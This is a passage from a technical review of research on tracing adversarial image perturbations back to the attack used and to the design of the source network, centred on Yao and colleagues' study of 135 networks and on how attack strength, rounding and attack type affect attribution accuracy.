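| JPEG residue, quality 75 | 85.1% | 72.1% |
| JPEG residue, quality 25 | 84.5% | not tested |
| Compressed-sensing residue | 55.4% | not tested |
| Attacked image | 54.8% | not tested |

The errors were concentrated at small ε. Nicholson and Emanuele also found ℓ2 attacks harder to classify than ℓ∞ ones, but their ℓ2 attacks were mostly weaker. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet50, an FGSM perturbation of 1 level has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. Three of the four original ℓ2 budgets (0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2) were smaller than that. The added budgets of 0.1 to 0.4, if spread evenly, change each value by 0.07 to 0.26 levels, and errors in the JPEG residue could easily hide changes that small.

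The labels also included strength, so confusing FGSM at 1 level with FGSM at 2 levels counted as a mistake. Strength is easy to find from the true perturbation because the size of an FGSM or PGD perturbation is usually close to its budget. This helps explain why the added attacks reduced accuracy by only two percentage points with true perturbations but thirteen with JPEG residues.

Nicholson and Emanuele checked whether the classifier might be recognising how much each attack degraded the picture. They found no obvious clusters by attack in two measures of image quality, but they say this doesn't rule out the explanation. They also checked whether each attack tended to produce its own wrong labels. PGD and Square produced similar labels, which they took as a sign that the wrong labels depend mainly on the attacked network. If so, the wrong label might help identify a source model, but an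 experiment with a single source model can't test that.

### Attacks that stop at the smallest change

DeepFool and CW look for a perturbation just large enough to change the label, so their perturbations are hard to separate from the image. For CW on Tiny ImageNet, Souri and colleagues' classifier was over 90% accurate when given the true perturbation but only 58% to 66% accurate when given the estimate. Most of the errors therefore came from estimating the perturbation, not from CW perturbations resembling those of other attacks. DeepFool is an exception, because the classifier was only 64% accurate even with the true perturbation.

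CW and DeepFool attacks are also hard to detect. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to tell attacked images from clean ones. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a simple version of their detector scored 94 for FGSM and 89 for PGD at 8 levels, but only 66 for CW and 67 for DeepFool. They also observed that some attacks produce noise-like perturbations and others more structured ones. A perturbation that follows the structure of the picture would be harder for a denoiser to separate from it.

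In speech, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues left the CW attack out of the training data and tested whether their system could flag it as unfamiliar. The error rate was 9% when the system only had to tell CW from other attacks, but 38% when it also had to tell CW from clean recordings, compared with 50% for guessing.

Attacks differ less in how easily they can be identified when the input is not an image. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studies attacks on systems that detect network intrusions. Its classifier distinguished eight attacks with 97% accuracy, with F1 scores of 1.00 for FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and between 0.93 and 0.95 for the two versions of CW.

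### Identifying the attack and identifying the source model

Most of these experiments identify the attack, not the source model. Souri and colleagues used four source models on each dataset but trained their classifier only to name the attack. That training doesn't require the classifier to distinguish source models, and it may learn to ignore their differences. Those differences can be visible, though. Krakover and colleagues show FGSM perturbations with clearly different patterns for a vision transformer and a convolutional network.

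*Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (2023) made the source model part of the label. It combined three attacks, five source models and 20 attack settings into 300 classes, with 160 training images per class. Accuracy was above the 0.3% expected from guessing, but the combined label makes it hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from recognising the source model.

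*Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues, 2024) tested identification of the attack and the source model separately. Accuracy was 86.5% for the attack, with eight options, and 72.3% for the source model, with four. The source model was harder to identify even with half as many options. An estimator that preserves the differences between attacks may still lose the differences between source models, which is a reason to train it together with the classifier that identifies them, as Yao and colleagues later did.

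## 2023 to 2025: inferring the design of 135 networks from attacks on them

Earlier experiments on source models gave the classifier only two to five ordinary networks to choose from, and these differed in many ways at once. Yao and colleagues trained 135 networks that vary along four chosen attributes, so they could measure how well a classifier infers each one. They released a preprint in 2023 and published the final version in 2025 at WACV, a computer vision conference.

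They took the idea from research on image generators, where a classifier infers a generator's design from its pictures. They expected this to be harder with attacks, because a generator produces the whole picture, while a source model affects an attacked image only through the perturbation. A monograph by Yao, Guo and colleagues covers both problems.

### The networks and the attacks

The five architectures are ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 and VGG13, where the number gives the depth in layers. Yao and colleagues combined each with kernels 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, with ReLU, tanh or ELU as the activation function, and with 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the weights removed. They trained one network for each of the 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations. They used one-shot pruning, which removes the smallest weights in a single round.

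They did this for CIFAR-10 and again for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For Tiny ImageNet they used only ResNet18, so there were 27 networks. On CIFAR-10 the networks classified between 81% and 95% of clean images correctly. The least accurate were ResNet18s with tanh and 7-pixel kernels.

Yao and colleagues then attacked each network on the dataset's 10,000 test images, which the network had not seen in training. They used seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, CW and several query-based methods, in ten versions altogether. For CIFAR-10 that gives 10 × 10,000 × 135, or 13.5 million attacked images. They trained the classifier on attacks on 80% of the images and tested it on attacks on the other 20%. For a single attack at a single strength, there were 1.08 million training examples and 270,000 test examples. Both sets included attacks on all 135 networks.

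### The classifier and its two training objectives

The classifier is small, with about 150,000 parameters. It has four convolutional layers of 64 channels, a layer of 128 units, and a separate output for each of the four attributes. Yao and colleagues wanted to see whether a simple network would be enough. They also wanted it to differ from the source models, because a classifier built like one of them might be biased towards that design. A fully connected network with 410,000 parameters did clearly worse.

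Let z be the classifier's input, either the true perturbation or the attacked image. Let hᵢ(z) be the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of attribute i, and yᵢ the correct value. Yao and colleagues train it to

minimise the average of Σᵢ CE( hᵢ(z), yᵢ ), with i running from 1 to 4

where CE is cross-entropy. The four outputs share every layer except the last, so a pattern that helps with one attribute is available for the other three.

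The second objective is for an investigator who lacks the clean original. It adds an estimator g, a denoising network that takes the attacked image x' and outputs an estimate of the perturbation:

minimise the average of β · |g(x') − (x' − x)| + Σᵢ CE( hᵢ(g(x')), yᵢ )

The first term measures how far the estimate is from the true perturbation. The second is the earlier classification loss, computed from the estimate. Yao and colleagues set β to 1. They first trained the classifier alone for 100 passes through the data and the estimator alone for 20, then trained both together for 50. According to the code released by the MSU OPTML Group, the estimator started from the denoiser that Gong and colleagues trained to match pixels only.

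With β at 1, the classification term probably dominates the joint training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the first term is an average over them, an estimator that outputs only zeros has a first term of about 0.03 for an 8-level FGSM attack. A classifier that guesses at random has a second term of ln 5 + 3 ln 3, or about 4.9. The estimator can therefore reduce the total loss a lot by exaggerating whatever helps the classifier, while adding little to the first term. As with the system of Souri and colleagues, a good score doesn't show that the estimate is faithful.

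### Accuracy for each attribute

The table shows the results for FGSM with a budget of 8 brightness levels, with all 135 networks as candidates.

| | Chance | CIFAR-10, true perturbation | CIFAR-10, estimated | CIFAR-100, true perturbation | CIFAR-100, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| Activation function | 33.3% | 95.7% | 92.2% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
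| Kernel size | 33.3% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of weights removed | 33.3% | 87.2% | 81.4% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| Weighted average | 28.6% | 95.3% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| All four correct | 0.7% | 82.0% | 72.7% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

Yao and colleagues report most of their results as the weighted average, in which each attribute counts in proportion to its number of possible values:

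score = Σᵢ Nᵢ · accuracyᵢ / Σᵢ Nᵢ

Nᵢ is 5 for architecture and 3 for each of the others. Guessing gets attribute i right with probability 1/Nᵢ, so each attribute adds 1 to the top of the fraction, and chance is 4/14, or 28.6%. In many of their experiments they fix the architecture and infer only the other three attributes, so chance is 3/9, or 33.3%. The probability of guessing all four right is 1/135, or 0.7%.

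A score of 35% on the three-attribute test is therefore almost worthless, even though it is far above the 0.7%. The weighted average also makes the results look more even than they are, because more than a third of it comes from architecture, one of the easier attributes.

The next table gives the three-attribute score for the same attack, with a separate classifier for each row.

| Source models | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
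|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet9 | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 80.4% | 95.5% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 82.3% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 63.1% | 86.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 84.9% | 96.9% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet9 | 75.6% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 70.3% | 91.2% | 97.1% |

The estimator closes most of the gap between using the attacked image and using the true perturbation, at least for this attack at this strength. VGG11 is the hardest architecture to infer and VGG13 the easiest, which is odd because they differ by only two layers.

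### Why pruning is the hardest attribute to read

On CIFAR-10, the classifier got at least one attribute wrong for 18% of the true perturbations. The pruning level was among the errors in about 70% of those cases.

The chain rule suggests a reason. Kernel size determines which pixels a weight can reach, and the activation function determines the slopes in the masks. The pruning method only sets the smallest weights to zero, and these tend to contribute least to the gradient. Pruning also hardly affected accuracy. The three ResNet9s with ReLU and 3-pixel kernels correctly classified 94.4%, 93.9% and 94.2% of clean images, in order of increasing pruning.

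Yao and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer among the 27 ResNet9 networks, using PGD with a budget of 8 levels. Attacks transferred more easily between networks that differed only in pruning, and the classifier often confused those networks. Attacks computed on ReLU networks transferred less well to tanh and ELU networks, and the classifier rarely confused ReLU networks with either type. Likewise, the input gradients of an unpruned ReLU network were more strongly correlated with those of its 37.5% pruned counterpart than with those of a tanh network.

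They then tried using this as a defence, by giving the target model a different design from the source model. When the designs were the same, the target classified none of the attacked images correctly. Changing only the pruning level raised its accuracy on these images to 10.9%, changing only the kernel size raised it to 31.2%, and changing only the activation function raised it to 50.1%. Changing all three raised it to 66.3%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Two networks that differ only in pruning share much of their gradient, so there is less to tell them apart.

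### One network for each design

Because each combination of attributes had only one network, the classifier could get every attribute right by recognising individual networks, without learning anything about kernels or activation functions in general. The 82.0% for all four attributes is also how often it picks the right network out of 135.

The classifier is easily large enough to work this way. Its last shared layer outputs 128 numbers. If the attacks from each network formed a tight cluster in that space, flat boundaries could divide the 135 clusters into almost any groups, including random ones. An easy control would be to shuffle the attribute labels among the networks and train again. If the classifier could still name the shuffled "kernel size" 98% of the time, the original 98.7% would be weak evidence that it had detected anything about kernels.

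The pattern of errors is some evidence for a general trace, because attacks on networks of similar design evidently produce similar perturbations. The error rates for architecture, activation function and kernel size add up to 7.8%, so only the pruning level was wrong in at least 10 of the 18 percentage points of error, or more than half of the mistakes. If the classifier had picked wrong networks at random, this would have been true of 1.5% of the mistakes.

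But shared weights may explain the similarity. One-shot pruning usually starts from a trained network. If Yao and colleagues made both pruned versions from the same unpruned network, the three would share many weights as well as a design.

The pruning result also most strongly suggests that the classifier recognized individual networks. Pruning has no obvious general effect on the signs of a gradient, yet the classifier identified the pruning level correctly 87% of the time from FGSM perturbations, which contain little besides those signs. It seems more likely that it learned which of these particular networks were pruned than that it learned a general effect of pruning.

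A small experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train three copies of each ResNet9 design from different starting weights, 81 networks in all, and hold out the third copy of each when training the classifier. If accuracy on the held-out copies stayed near the original figure, the attacks would carry a trace of the design, whereas a fall to chance would mean the classifier had been recognising individual networks.

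Part of this is possible with the existing networks. One could leave out all three pruning levels of the tanh ResNet18 with 5-pixel kernels, for example, train the classifier on everything else, and test whether it still identifies the kernel size correctly. In a related test, Yao and colleagues trained on attacks from one architecture and tested on attacks from another, and accuracy fell quickly. But that test changed both the architecture and the individual networks, so either could have caused the drop.

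### The missing experiment, run on super-resolution networks

In *Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks*, Vonderfecht and Liu (2024) ran this experiment on a different kind of network, which enlarges a small picture and fills in the missing detail. They trained 180 of these networks, varying the architecture, enlargement factor, loss function, training images and random seed, and added 25 that other researchers had published. They enlarged 1,000 photographs with each network and trained classifiers on the enlarged images.

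Some of these networks differed only in their seed. Among three such networks, the classifier picked the right one 98.6% of the time, against 33% for guessing. Vonderfecht and Liu note that earlier work had found the same effect in image generators. So at least in networks that output images, the seed alone can leave enough of a trace to identify an individual network.

They then trained classifiers on networks with two of the seeds and tested them on networks with the third. The classifiers identified the enlargement factor 100% of the time, the loss function 98.6% of the time, and the architecture, which had five options, 74.2% of the time. When a classifier had seen the same networks in training, it identified the exact one out of 180 about 96% of the time, so it would identify the architecture at least that often. By this comparison, switching to new seeds lowered accuracy on architecture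 by about 22 percentage points, though it was still far above the 20% expected from guessing.

The classifier did much worse on networks from other researchers. Eleven of them used one of the five familiar architectures, and the classifier identified it correctly 22.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Vonderfecht and Liu suspect that differences in training, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, caused the drop. Changing the loss function had a similar effect in their own networks. When the classifier was trained without any networks that used the simplest loss, it identified the architecture of those networks with 20.8% accuracy.

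These percentages can't be applied to adversarial perturbations, which depend on a network's gradients and not on its output. But they suggest that changing only the seed would be too easy a test. Yao and colleagues trained all their networks on a given dataset with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. An attacker would more likely download a network that someone else had trained differently. A convincing test would have to vary the training recipe as well as the seed.

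### Larger images and later work

The largest pictures in the study by Yao and colleagues are 64 by 64 pixels. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, from about the same time, used ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224. Besides its 300-class test, it included a simpler one with 15 classes, one for each pairing of three attacks (FGSM, PGD and CW) with five pretrained networks (InceptionV3, ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19). A ResNet101 trained on 3,200 attacked images per class correctly identified both the attack and the source model 96% to 98% of the time (the paper's text and table give different averages), compared with 6.7% by chance.

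So larger images don't by themselves prevent the inference, and the classifier didn't need the clean originals. But the FGSM and PGD budgets ranged from 10 to 200 brightness levels, while Yao and colleagues used at most 16. There was again only one network per architecture. The attacks on VGG16 and VGG19 overlapped slightly in the classifier's representation, which the paper attributes to their similar structure. This overlap is weak evidence that related designs leave a shared trace.

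As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested the parsing of adversarial perturbations on held-out networks of known designs, or extended it to vision transformers. A classifier could probably tell a transformer from a convolutional network, because transformer gradients contain patch grids. Whether it could also infer finer attributes, such as the number of layers, is unknown.

In the closest later work, Choi and colleagues try to recover the parameters of the attacker's model instead of choosing from a list of designs. They also test whether more attacks help, which matters to an investigator who has many images from one attacker. For quadratic models with 12 inputs, the recovery score was 0.46 to 0.48 with 100 observed attacks and 0.49 to 0.50 with 5,000, on the scale where 1 is as good as knowing the truth.

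## Why stronger perturbations make the source model easier to identify

Yao and colleagues ran their attacks at several strengths and trained a separate classifier for each. The results below are for the 27 ResNet9 networks on CIFAR-10. The classifier infers the kernel size, activation function and pruning level, and guessing would score 33.3%. Strengths are in brightness levels for FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD, and in ℓ2 length for ℓ2 PGD.

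| Attack | ε | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 60.1% | 85.3% | 96.8% |
| FGSM | 8 | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| FGSM | 12 | 86.5% | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| FGSM | 16 | 90.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 4 | 50.5% | 76.4% | 96.0% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 8 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 12 | 76.7% | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 16 | 75.6% | 87.0% | 91.3% |
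| PGD ℓ2 | 0.25 | 36.8% | 62.2% | 99.7% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 0.5 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 0.75 | 62.7% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 1 | 71.7% | 91.7% | 99.3% |

Going from the weakest attack to the strongest raises accuracy by 25 to 35 percentage points when the classifier gets the attacked image. When it gets the true perturbation instead, accuracy doesn't improve, and for ℓ∞ PGD it drops by almost five points. So a stronger attack mainly makes the perturbation easier to separate from the image, and doesn't seem to put more information about the source model into it.

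In one version of their paper, Yao and colleagues write without qualification that accuracy improves with attack strength. In another, they limit the claim to attacked images and estimated perturbations, which is what the results support.

The other source models follow the same pattern. In all seven combinations of dataset and architecture that Yao and colleagues tested, raising the FGSM budget from 4 to 16 levels increased accuracy on attacked images by 28 to 42 percentage points, while accuracy on true perturbations varied by less than one point. The contrast is sharpest for ℓ2 PGD on Tiny ImageNet, where raising the budget from 0.25 to 1 increased accuracy on estimated perturbations from 35.7%, close to chance, to 88.8%. Accuracy on true perturbations stayed at 99.6% or 99.7%.

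A stricter measure is how often the classifier gets all four attributes right among all 135 networks (0.7% by guessing).

| Attack | ε | CIFAR-10, estimated | CIFAR-10, true | CIFAR-100, estimated | CIFAR-100, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 54.8% | 81.9% | 47.8% | 75.1% |
| FGSM | 8 | 72.7% | 82.0% | 65.3% | 74.8% |
| FGSM | 12 | 78.6% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| FGSM | 16 | 80.8% | 82.3% | 73.3% | 75.0% |
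| PGD ℓ∞ | 4 | 32.6% | 78.7% | 25.6% | 69.7% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 8 | 46.1% | 73.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 12 | 57.1% | 73.3% | 45.3% | 59.3% |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 16 | 50.6% | 62.7% | 39.0% | 48.4% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 97.8% | 16.3% | 95.3% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 0.5 | 45.4% | 96.9% | 38.9% | 93.1% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 0.75 | 57.1% | 95.4% | 49.0% | 89.9% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 1 | 63.0% | 93.6% | 54.1% | 86.7% |

On CIFAR-10, using the true FGSM perturbation gives about 82% accuracy, which is the ceiling for estimated perturbations. At a strength of 16 levels, accuracy with the estimates comes within two points of that ceiling. Pruning is the hardest attribute to infer and benefits most from stronger perturbations. With estimated FGSM perturbations, accuracy rises from 70.0% to 86.6% for pruning and from 91.6% to 98.4% for kernel size.

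Earlier experiments are also consistent with this. Goebel and colleagues found FGSM easier to trace with a step of 3 levels than with a step of 1, and in Nicholson and Emanuele's experiments, errors were concentrated at small ε.

### FGSM has the same sign pattern at every strength

For FGSM, one can say exactly why strength adds nothing to the true perturbation. Ignoring clipping, the perturbation is

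δ = ε · s, with s = sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The pattern s depends on the clean image and the network, but not on ε. Multiplying a 4-level perturbation by four gives exactly the 16-level perturbation for the same image and network. An investigator can therefore recover s from either perturbation, and s is all the information the perturbation contains about the network.

A classifier can compensate for the change in perturbation size. If it works on perturbations of 16 levels, multiplying its first-layer weights by four makes it work equally well on the same perturbations scaled down to 4 levels. The measured accuracies range from 96.8% to 96.9%, a difference that chance variation in training could explain.

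Clipping changes this very little. A 16-level attack can raise a value of 250 by only 5 levels, to the maximum of 255, but the sign of the change is still visible. If a value is already at 255 and the attack pushes it up, the value stays the same and the sign is lost. This happens at every strength, so a stronger attack loses no more signs than a weaker one.

### A simple model of detection

The true perturbation may have the same pattern at every strength, but as ε increases, it becomes larger relative to the image that obscures it. A toy model gives an idea of how much this matters, using made-up numbers rather than experimental results.

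Suppose an investigator has narrowed the source down to two networks, A and B, and knows which sign pattern each would have produced for this image. The patterns differ in a fraction q of the n values. The investigator's estimate of the clean image has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ in each value.

Values where the two patterns agree don't help to decide between the networks. In each of the other qn values, an attack using one network would have added ε and an attack using the other would have subtracted it. If both networks are equally likely to be the source, the best test multiplies the observed change in each of these values by A's sign and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the investigator names A.

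When A is the source, the total is qnε on average, with a standard deviation of σ√(qn). When B is the source, the average is −qnε. The test is therefore wrong with probability

error = Φ( −ε√(qn) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 values. If the patterns differ in 1% of them, or about 31, and σ is 20 levels, the test is wrong 13% of the time at ε = 4, 1.3% at ε = 8, and less than once in 100,000 at ε = 16. If the investigator has the clean original, σ is zero and the test is never wrong, however small ε is. This corresponds to the true-perturbation column for FGSM, where strength makes no difference.

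Only the ratio of ε to σ matters in this formula, so cutting the noise to a third helps as much as tripling the strength. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that their estimator cut the noise by roughly that much. For FGSM on ResNet9, estimated perturbations at 4 levels gave 85.3% and attacked images at 12 levels gave 86.5%. The two figures differ by at most 1.3 points for all six combinations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The estimator helped more on Tiny ImageNet, where it gave 84.3% at 4 levels, while attacked images gave 79.6% even at 16 levels.

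The estimator can't add information, so the Tiny ImageNet images attacked at 4 levels must have contained enough information to identify the source model with at least 84.3% accuracy. Without the estimator, the classifier scored only 37.2% on them, barely better than guessing. The "noise" in these experiments is therefore partly picture detail that the classifier hadn't learned to ignore. A classifier's failure on weak attacks is only weak evidence that the trace is too faint to find.

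The toy model leaves out the hardest part of the real problem, which is that the investigator doesn't know the two patterns. They are different for every image, so the investigator needs a classifier that has learned what many patterns from the same kind of network have in common. This is why the real classifiers still make mistakes even when they are given the true perturbation, with no noise. The toy model also overstates how well a photograph hides a noise-like perturbation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so they hide the perturbation less well than independent errors of the same size would.

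### Rounding to whole brightness levels

Subtracting the clean original from the adversarial image removes the picture, but rounding error remains if the attacker saved the image as an ordinary 8-bit file. The effect of this error depends on the attack.

Rounding to whole levels when the image is saved doesn't change FGSM perturbations of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, because they are already whole numbers. With weaker FGSM attacks, rounding either erases the perturbation or preserves its whole sign pattern. At ε = 0.4, every value rounds back to where it started, so the saved file is identical to the original. At ε = 0.6, every change rounds to a full level.

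ℓ∞ PGD also produces whole levels if it starts from the clean image and takes whole-level steps, as Yao and colleagues' settings allow for budgets of 8 levels and above. If it starts from a random point, the changes can have any fractional part, and rounding shifts each of them by up to half a level. That is a small error compared with a budget of 8 or 16.

ℓ2 PGD is more exposed. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.25 spread evenly is only 1.15 levels per value, and on the larger Tiny ImageNet pictures it is 0.58. In practice the changes are uneven, and any change smaller than half a level disappears. As an illustration, suppose the changes follow a normal distribution. Rounding would then erase about 34% of them on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Tiny ImageNet. With a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, it would erase only 9%.

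So for ℓ2 attacks, and for CW with its small perturbations, strength could matter even to an investigator who has the clean original. Yao and colleagues don't mention rounding. If they used unrounded perturbations, their accuracy of 99.7% at a budget of 0.25 is probably too high for images recovered from files. Rounding matters much less when the investigator has only the attacked image, because the error it adds, about 0.3 levels per value, is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the clean image.

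### The peak at 12 levels for ℓ∞ PGD

ℓ∞ PGD breaks the pattern in two places. Accuracy on attacked images peaks at 12 levels instead of 16, and accuracy on true perturbations declines. The first is probably a side effect of the step sizes. All four versions took ten steps:

| Budget ε | Step size α | α/ε | Furthest ten steps could reach without projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5 |
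| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.167 | 20 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.125 | 20 |

The version with a budget of 12 levels took larger steps relative to its budget than the other three. Among those three, accuracy rises with strength, from 50.5% to 66.6% to 75.6% on attacked images and from 76.4% to 83.2% to 87.0% on estimated perturbations.

The attacks at 12 and 16 levels are also very similar. Both take steps of 2 levels, so if both start from the clean image, their first six steps are identical, because six steps can't go beyond 12 levels. After that, the larger budget helps only for pixels whose gradient has nearly always had the same sign. If a pixel's gradient has one sign in eight of the ten steps and the opposite sign in the other two, the pixel moves a net six steps. It ends up 12 levels from its original value under either budget, unless the projection has cut it back along the way. Raising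 the budget by a third, from 12 to 16 levels, therefore makes the perturbation less than a third larger.

The peak on attacked images is not very consistent either. When the perturbation size increased from 12 to 16 levels, accuracy on these images fell in three of the seven combinations of dataset and architecture and rose slightly in the other four. But accuracy on estimated and true perturbations fell in all seven, so something besides the size of the perturbation must have changed.

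### Why PGD perturbations become harder to read

Accuracy on true perturbations still declines when the 12-level version is left out. With the ratio of step size to budget held constant, accuracy on ResNet9 falls from 96.0% to 95.1% to 91.3% as the perturbations get stronger. Most of the loss is in identifying the pruning level. With all 135 CIFAR-10 networks as candidates, accuracy on that attribute falls from 84.4% at 4 levels to 71.7% at 16, while accuracy on each of the other three attributes falls by about two or three points.

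Yao and colleagues don't explain the decline. A likely reason is that PGD combines gradients from a different version of the image at each step. With a small budget, these versions all stay close to the original, so few of the network's units switch on or off between them and the gradients have similar signs. The sum then looks much like an FGSM perturbation. With a larger budget, the later gradients come from images where different units are active, and adding them up blurs the pattern each would show on its own.

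(The PGD formula printed in the paper computes every gradient at the clean image. Taken literally, that would make ℓ∞ PGD the same as FGSM, because ten identical steps exceed the budget in all four versions and the projection would set every value to plus or minus ε. The two attacks gave different results, so the experiments evidently recomputed the gradient.)

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of steps and the step size separately, keeping the budget at 8 levels and using true perturbations from the ResNet9 networks. Accuracy fell by about one point, from 95.1% with 10 steps to between 93.9% and 94.1% with 20, 40 or 80. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels, with 10 steps and the same ratio of step size to budget, lowered accuracy by nearly four points. This suggests that the distance between the images matters more than the number of gradient steps.

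Larger steps raised accuracy slightly, from 95.1% with steps of 1 level to 95.9%, 96.1% and 96.2% with steps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 levels. Larger steps push more pixels to the edge of the allowed range, which makes the perturbation more like FGSM's pattern of plus and minus ε. This is consistent with the 12-level attack doing better than the results for neighbouring attacks would suggest. However, the step-size test covered only one budget and only true perturbations.

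ℓ2 PGD provides a cleaner comparison, because all four versions took ten steps of one fifth of the budget. Accuracy on true perturbations still declined as the budget grew. The share with all four attributes correct fell from 97.8% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.3% to 86.7% on CIFAR-100. Uneven step ratios can't have caused this.

VGG11 doesn't quite fit the explanation. Its accuracy on true ℓ∞ PGD perturbations rose from 91.8% at 4 levels to 94.1% at 12, where it exceeded FGSM's 92.7%, then fell to 91.9% at 16. Gradients from several images may both blur the pattern and give the classifier more evidence about the network, and for VGG11 the extra evidence may have outweighed the blurring at moderate strengths. One could test the distance explanation directly by training classifiers on single gradients computed at images 4, 8 and 16 levels from the original.

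### When the training and test strengths differ

In all the results so far, the classifier was trained and tested on perturbations of the same strength, but an investigator may not know how strong the attack was. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by training the classifier on ℓ∞ PGD perturbations of one strength and testing it on those of another, again using true perturbations from the ResNet9 networks. Each pair of strengths has two results, because either strength can be used for training.

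| Strengths used for training and testing | Accuracy in the two directions |
|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 47.2% and 71.9% |
| 8 and 12 | 61.1% and 66.2% |
| 12 and 16 | 53.6% and 74.5% |
| 4 and 12 | 39.7% and 56.1% |
| 8 and 16 | 53.2% and 66.1% |
| 4 and 16 | 35.3% and 39.9% |

When the two strengths matched, accuracy was between 91.3% and 96.0%. Even the mildest mismatch lowered it by about 17 points, and when the strengths were 4 and 16 levels, the classifier did little better than guessing. Yao and colleagues conclude that accuracy is higher when the two strengths are closer, which holds overall but not for every pair.

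The other attack settings matter much less. Classifiers trained on attacks with one number of steps and tested on attacks with another, from 10 to 80, were still right at least 93.5% of the time. When classifiers were trained on one step size and tested on another, using sizes of 1 and 2.5 levels, accuracy was 89.0% in one direction and 90.3% in the other.

Much of the loss from mismatched strengths may be avoidable, because a neural network doesn't automatically recognize the same pattern at a different strength. For FGSM, dividing the true perturbation by its largest entry would leave only the sign pattern and remove the mismatch. For PGD, the same division would correct the overall size but not the changes in the pattern. An investigator who has the clean original can also read the strength from the largest entry and use a classifier trained at that strength. With only the attacked image,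 they would have to estimate the strength first or train one classifier on attacks of many strengths.

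## How the leakage differs between attack methods

Attacks differ in strength and in how much of the gradient they preserve. The table compares the four gradient-based attacks, each at the middle of the strengths Yao and colleagues used. It shows how often the classifier got all four attributes right on CIFAR-10, with all 135 networks as candidates. Guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time.

| Attack | What remains of the gradient | True perturbation | Estimated perturbation |
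|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 levels | signs at one image | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| PGD ℓ∞, 8 levels | signs from ten images, added up and clipped | 73.1% | 46.1% |
| PGD ℓ2, 0.5 | relative magnitudes from ten images, added up | 96.9% | 45.4% |
| CW, c = 1 | the end point of a search for a small change | 79.3% | 19.4% |

When the investigator has the true perturbation, ℓ2 PGD clearly reveals the most about the model that produced it. FGSM reveals the most by a wide margin when only an estimate is available, and ℓ2 PGD drops to third. Results on CIFAR-100 are similar, except that CW falls to 9.2% with estimated perturbations.

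### Signs and relative magnitudes

If three entries of the input gradient are 6, 0.5 and −3, FGSM with a budget of 8 levels changes the corresponding values by +8, +8 and −8, which hides the difference in size between the first two entries. A single ℓ2 step preserves the ratio 12 : 1 : −6. ℓ∞ PGD discards the magnitudes at every step, but its total perturbation still shows how consistent each sign was across steps. A value that ends up only 2 levels from where it started probably had a gradient that kept changing sign.

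The magnitudes seem to help with every attribute about equally. When the attack changes from FGSM to ℓ2 PGD, the error rate with true perturbations falls roughly sixfold for each attribute: from 2.2% to 0.4% for architecture, from 4.3% to 0.6% for activation function, from 1.3% to 0.2% for kernel size and from 12.8% to 2.2% for pruning. The results don't show a larger benefit for pruning, which might have been expected because Suwal and colleagues found that pruning changes how concentrated the gradient is, and FGSM erases concentration completely.

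### Comparing attacks at the same size

The middle settings are not equally strong. An FGSM perturbation that changes all n values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 picture √n is about 55, which gives these lengths, ignoring clipping:

| ℓ∞ budget in levels | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length | 0.87 | 1.74 | 2.61 | 3.48 |

An FGSM perturbation at 8 levels has more than three times the ℓ2 norm of an ℓ2 PGD perturbation at 0.5, and five times that of the average CW perturbation.

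The ℓ2 length is the natural measure here because of how detection works. In the toy model with two candidate networks, suppose the networks would produce perturbations δ_A and δ_B. For any attack, not just FGSM, the best test is wrong with probability

error = Φ( −‖δ_A − δ_B‖₂ / 2σ )

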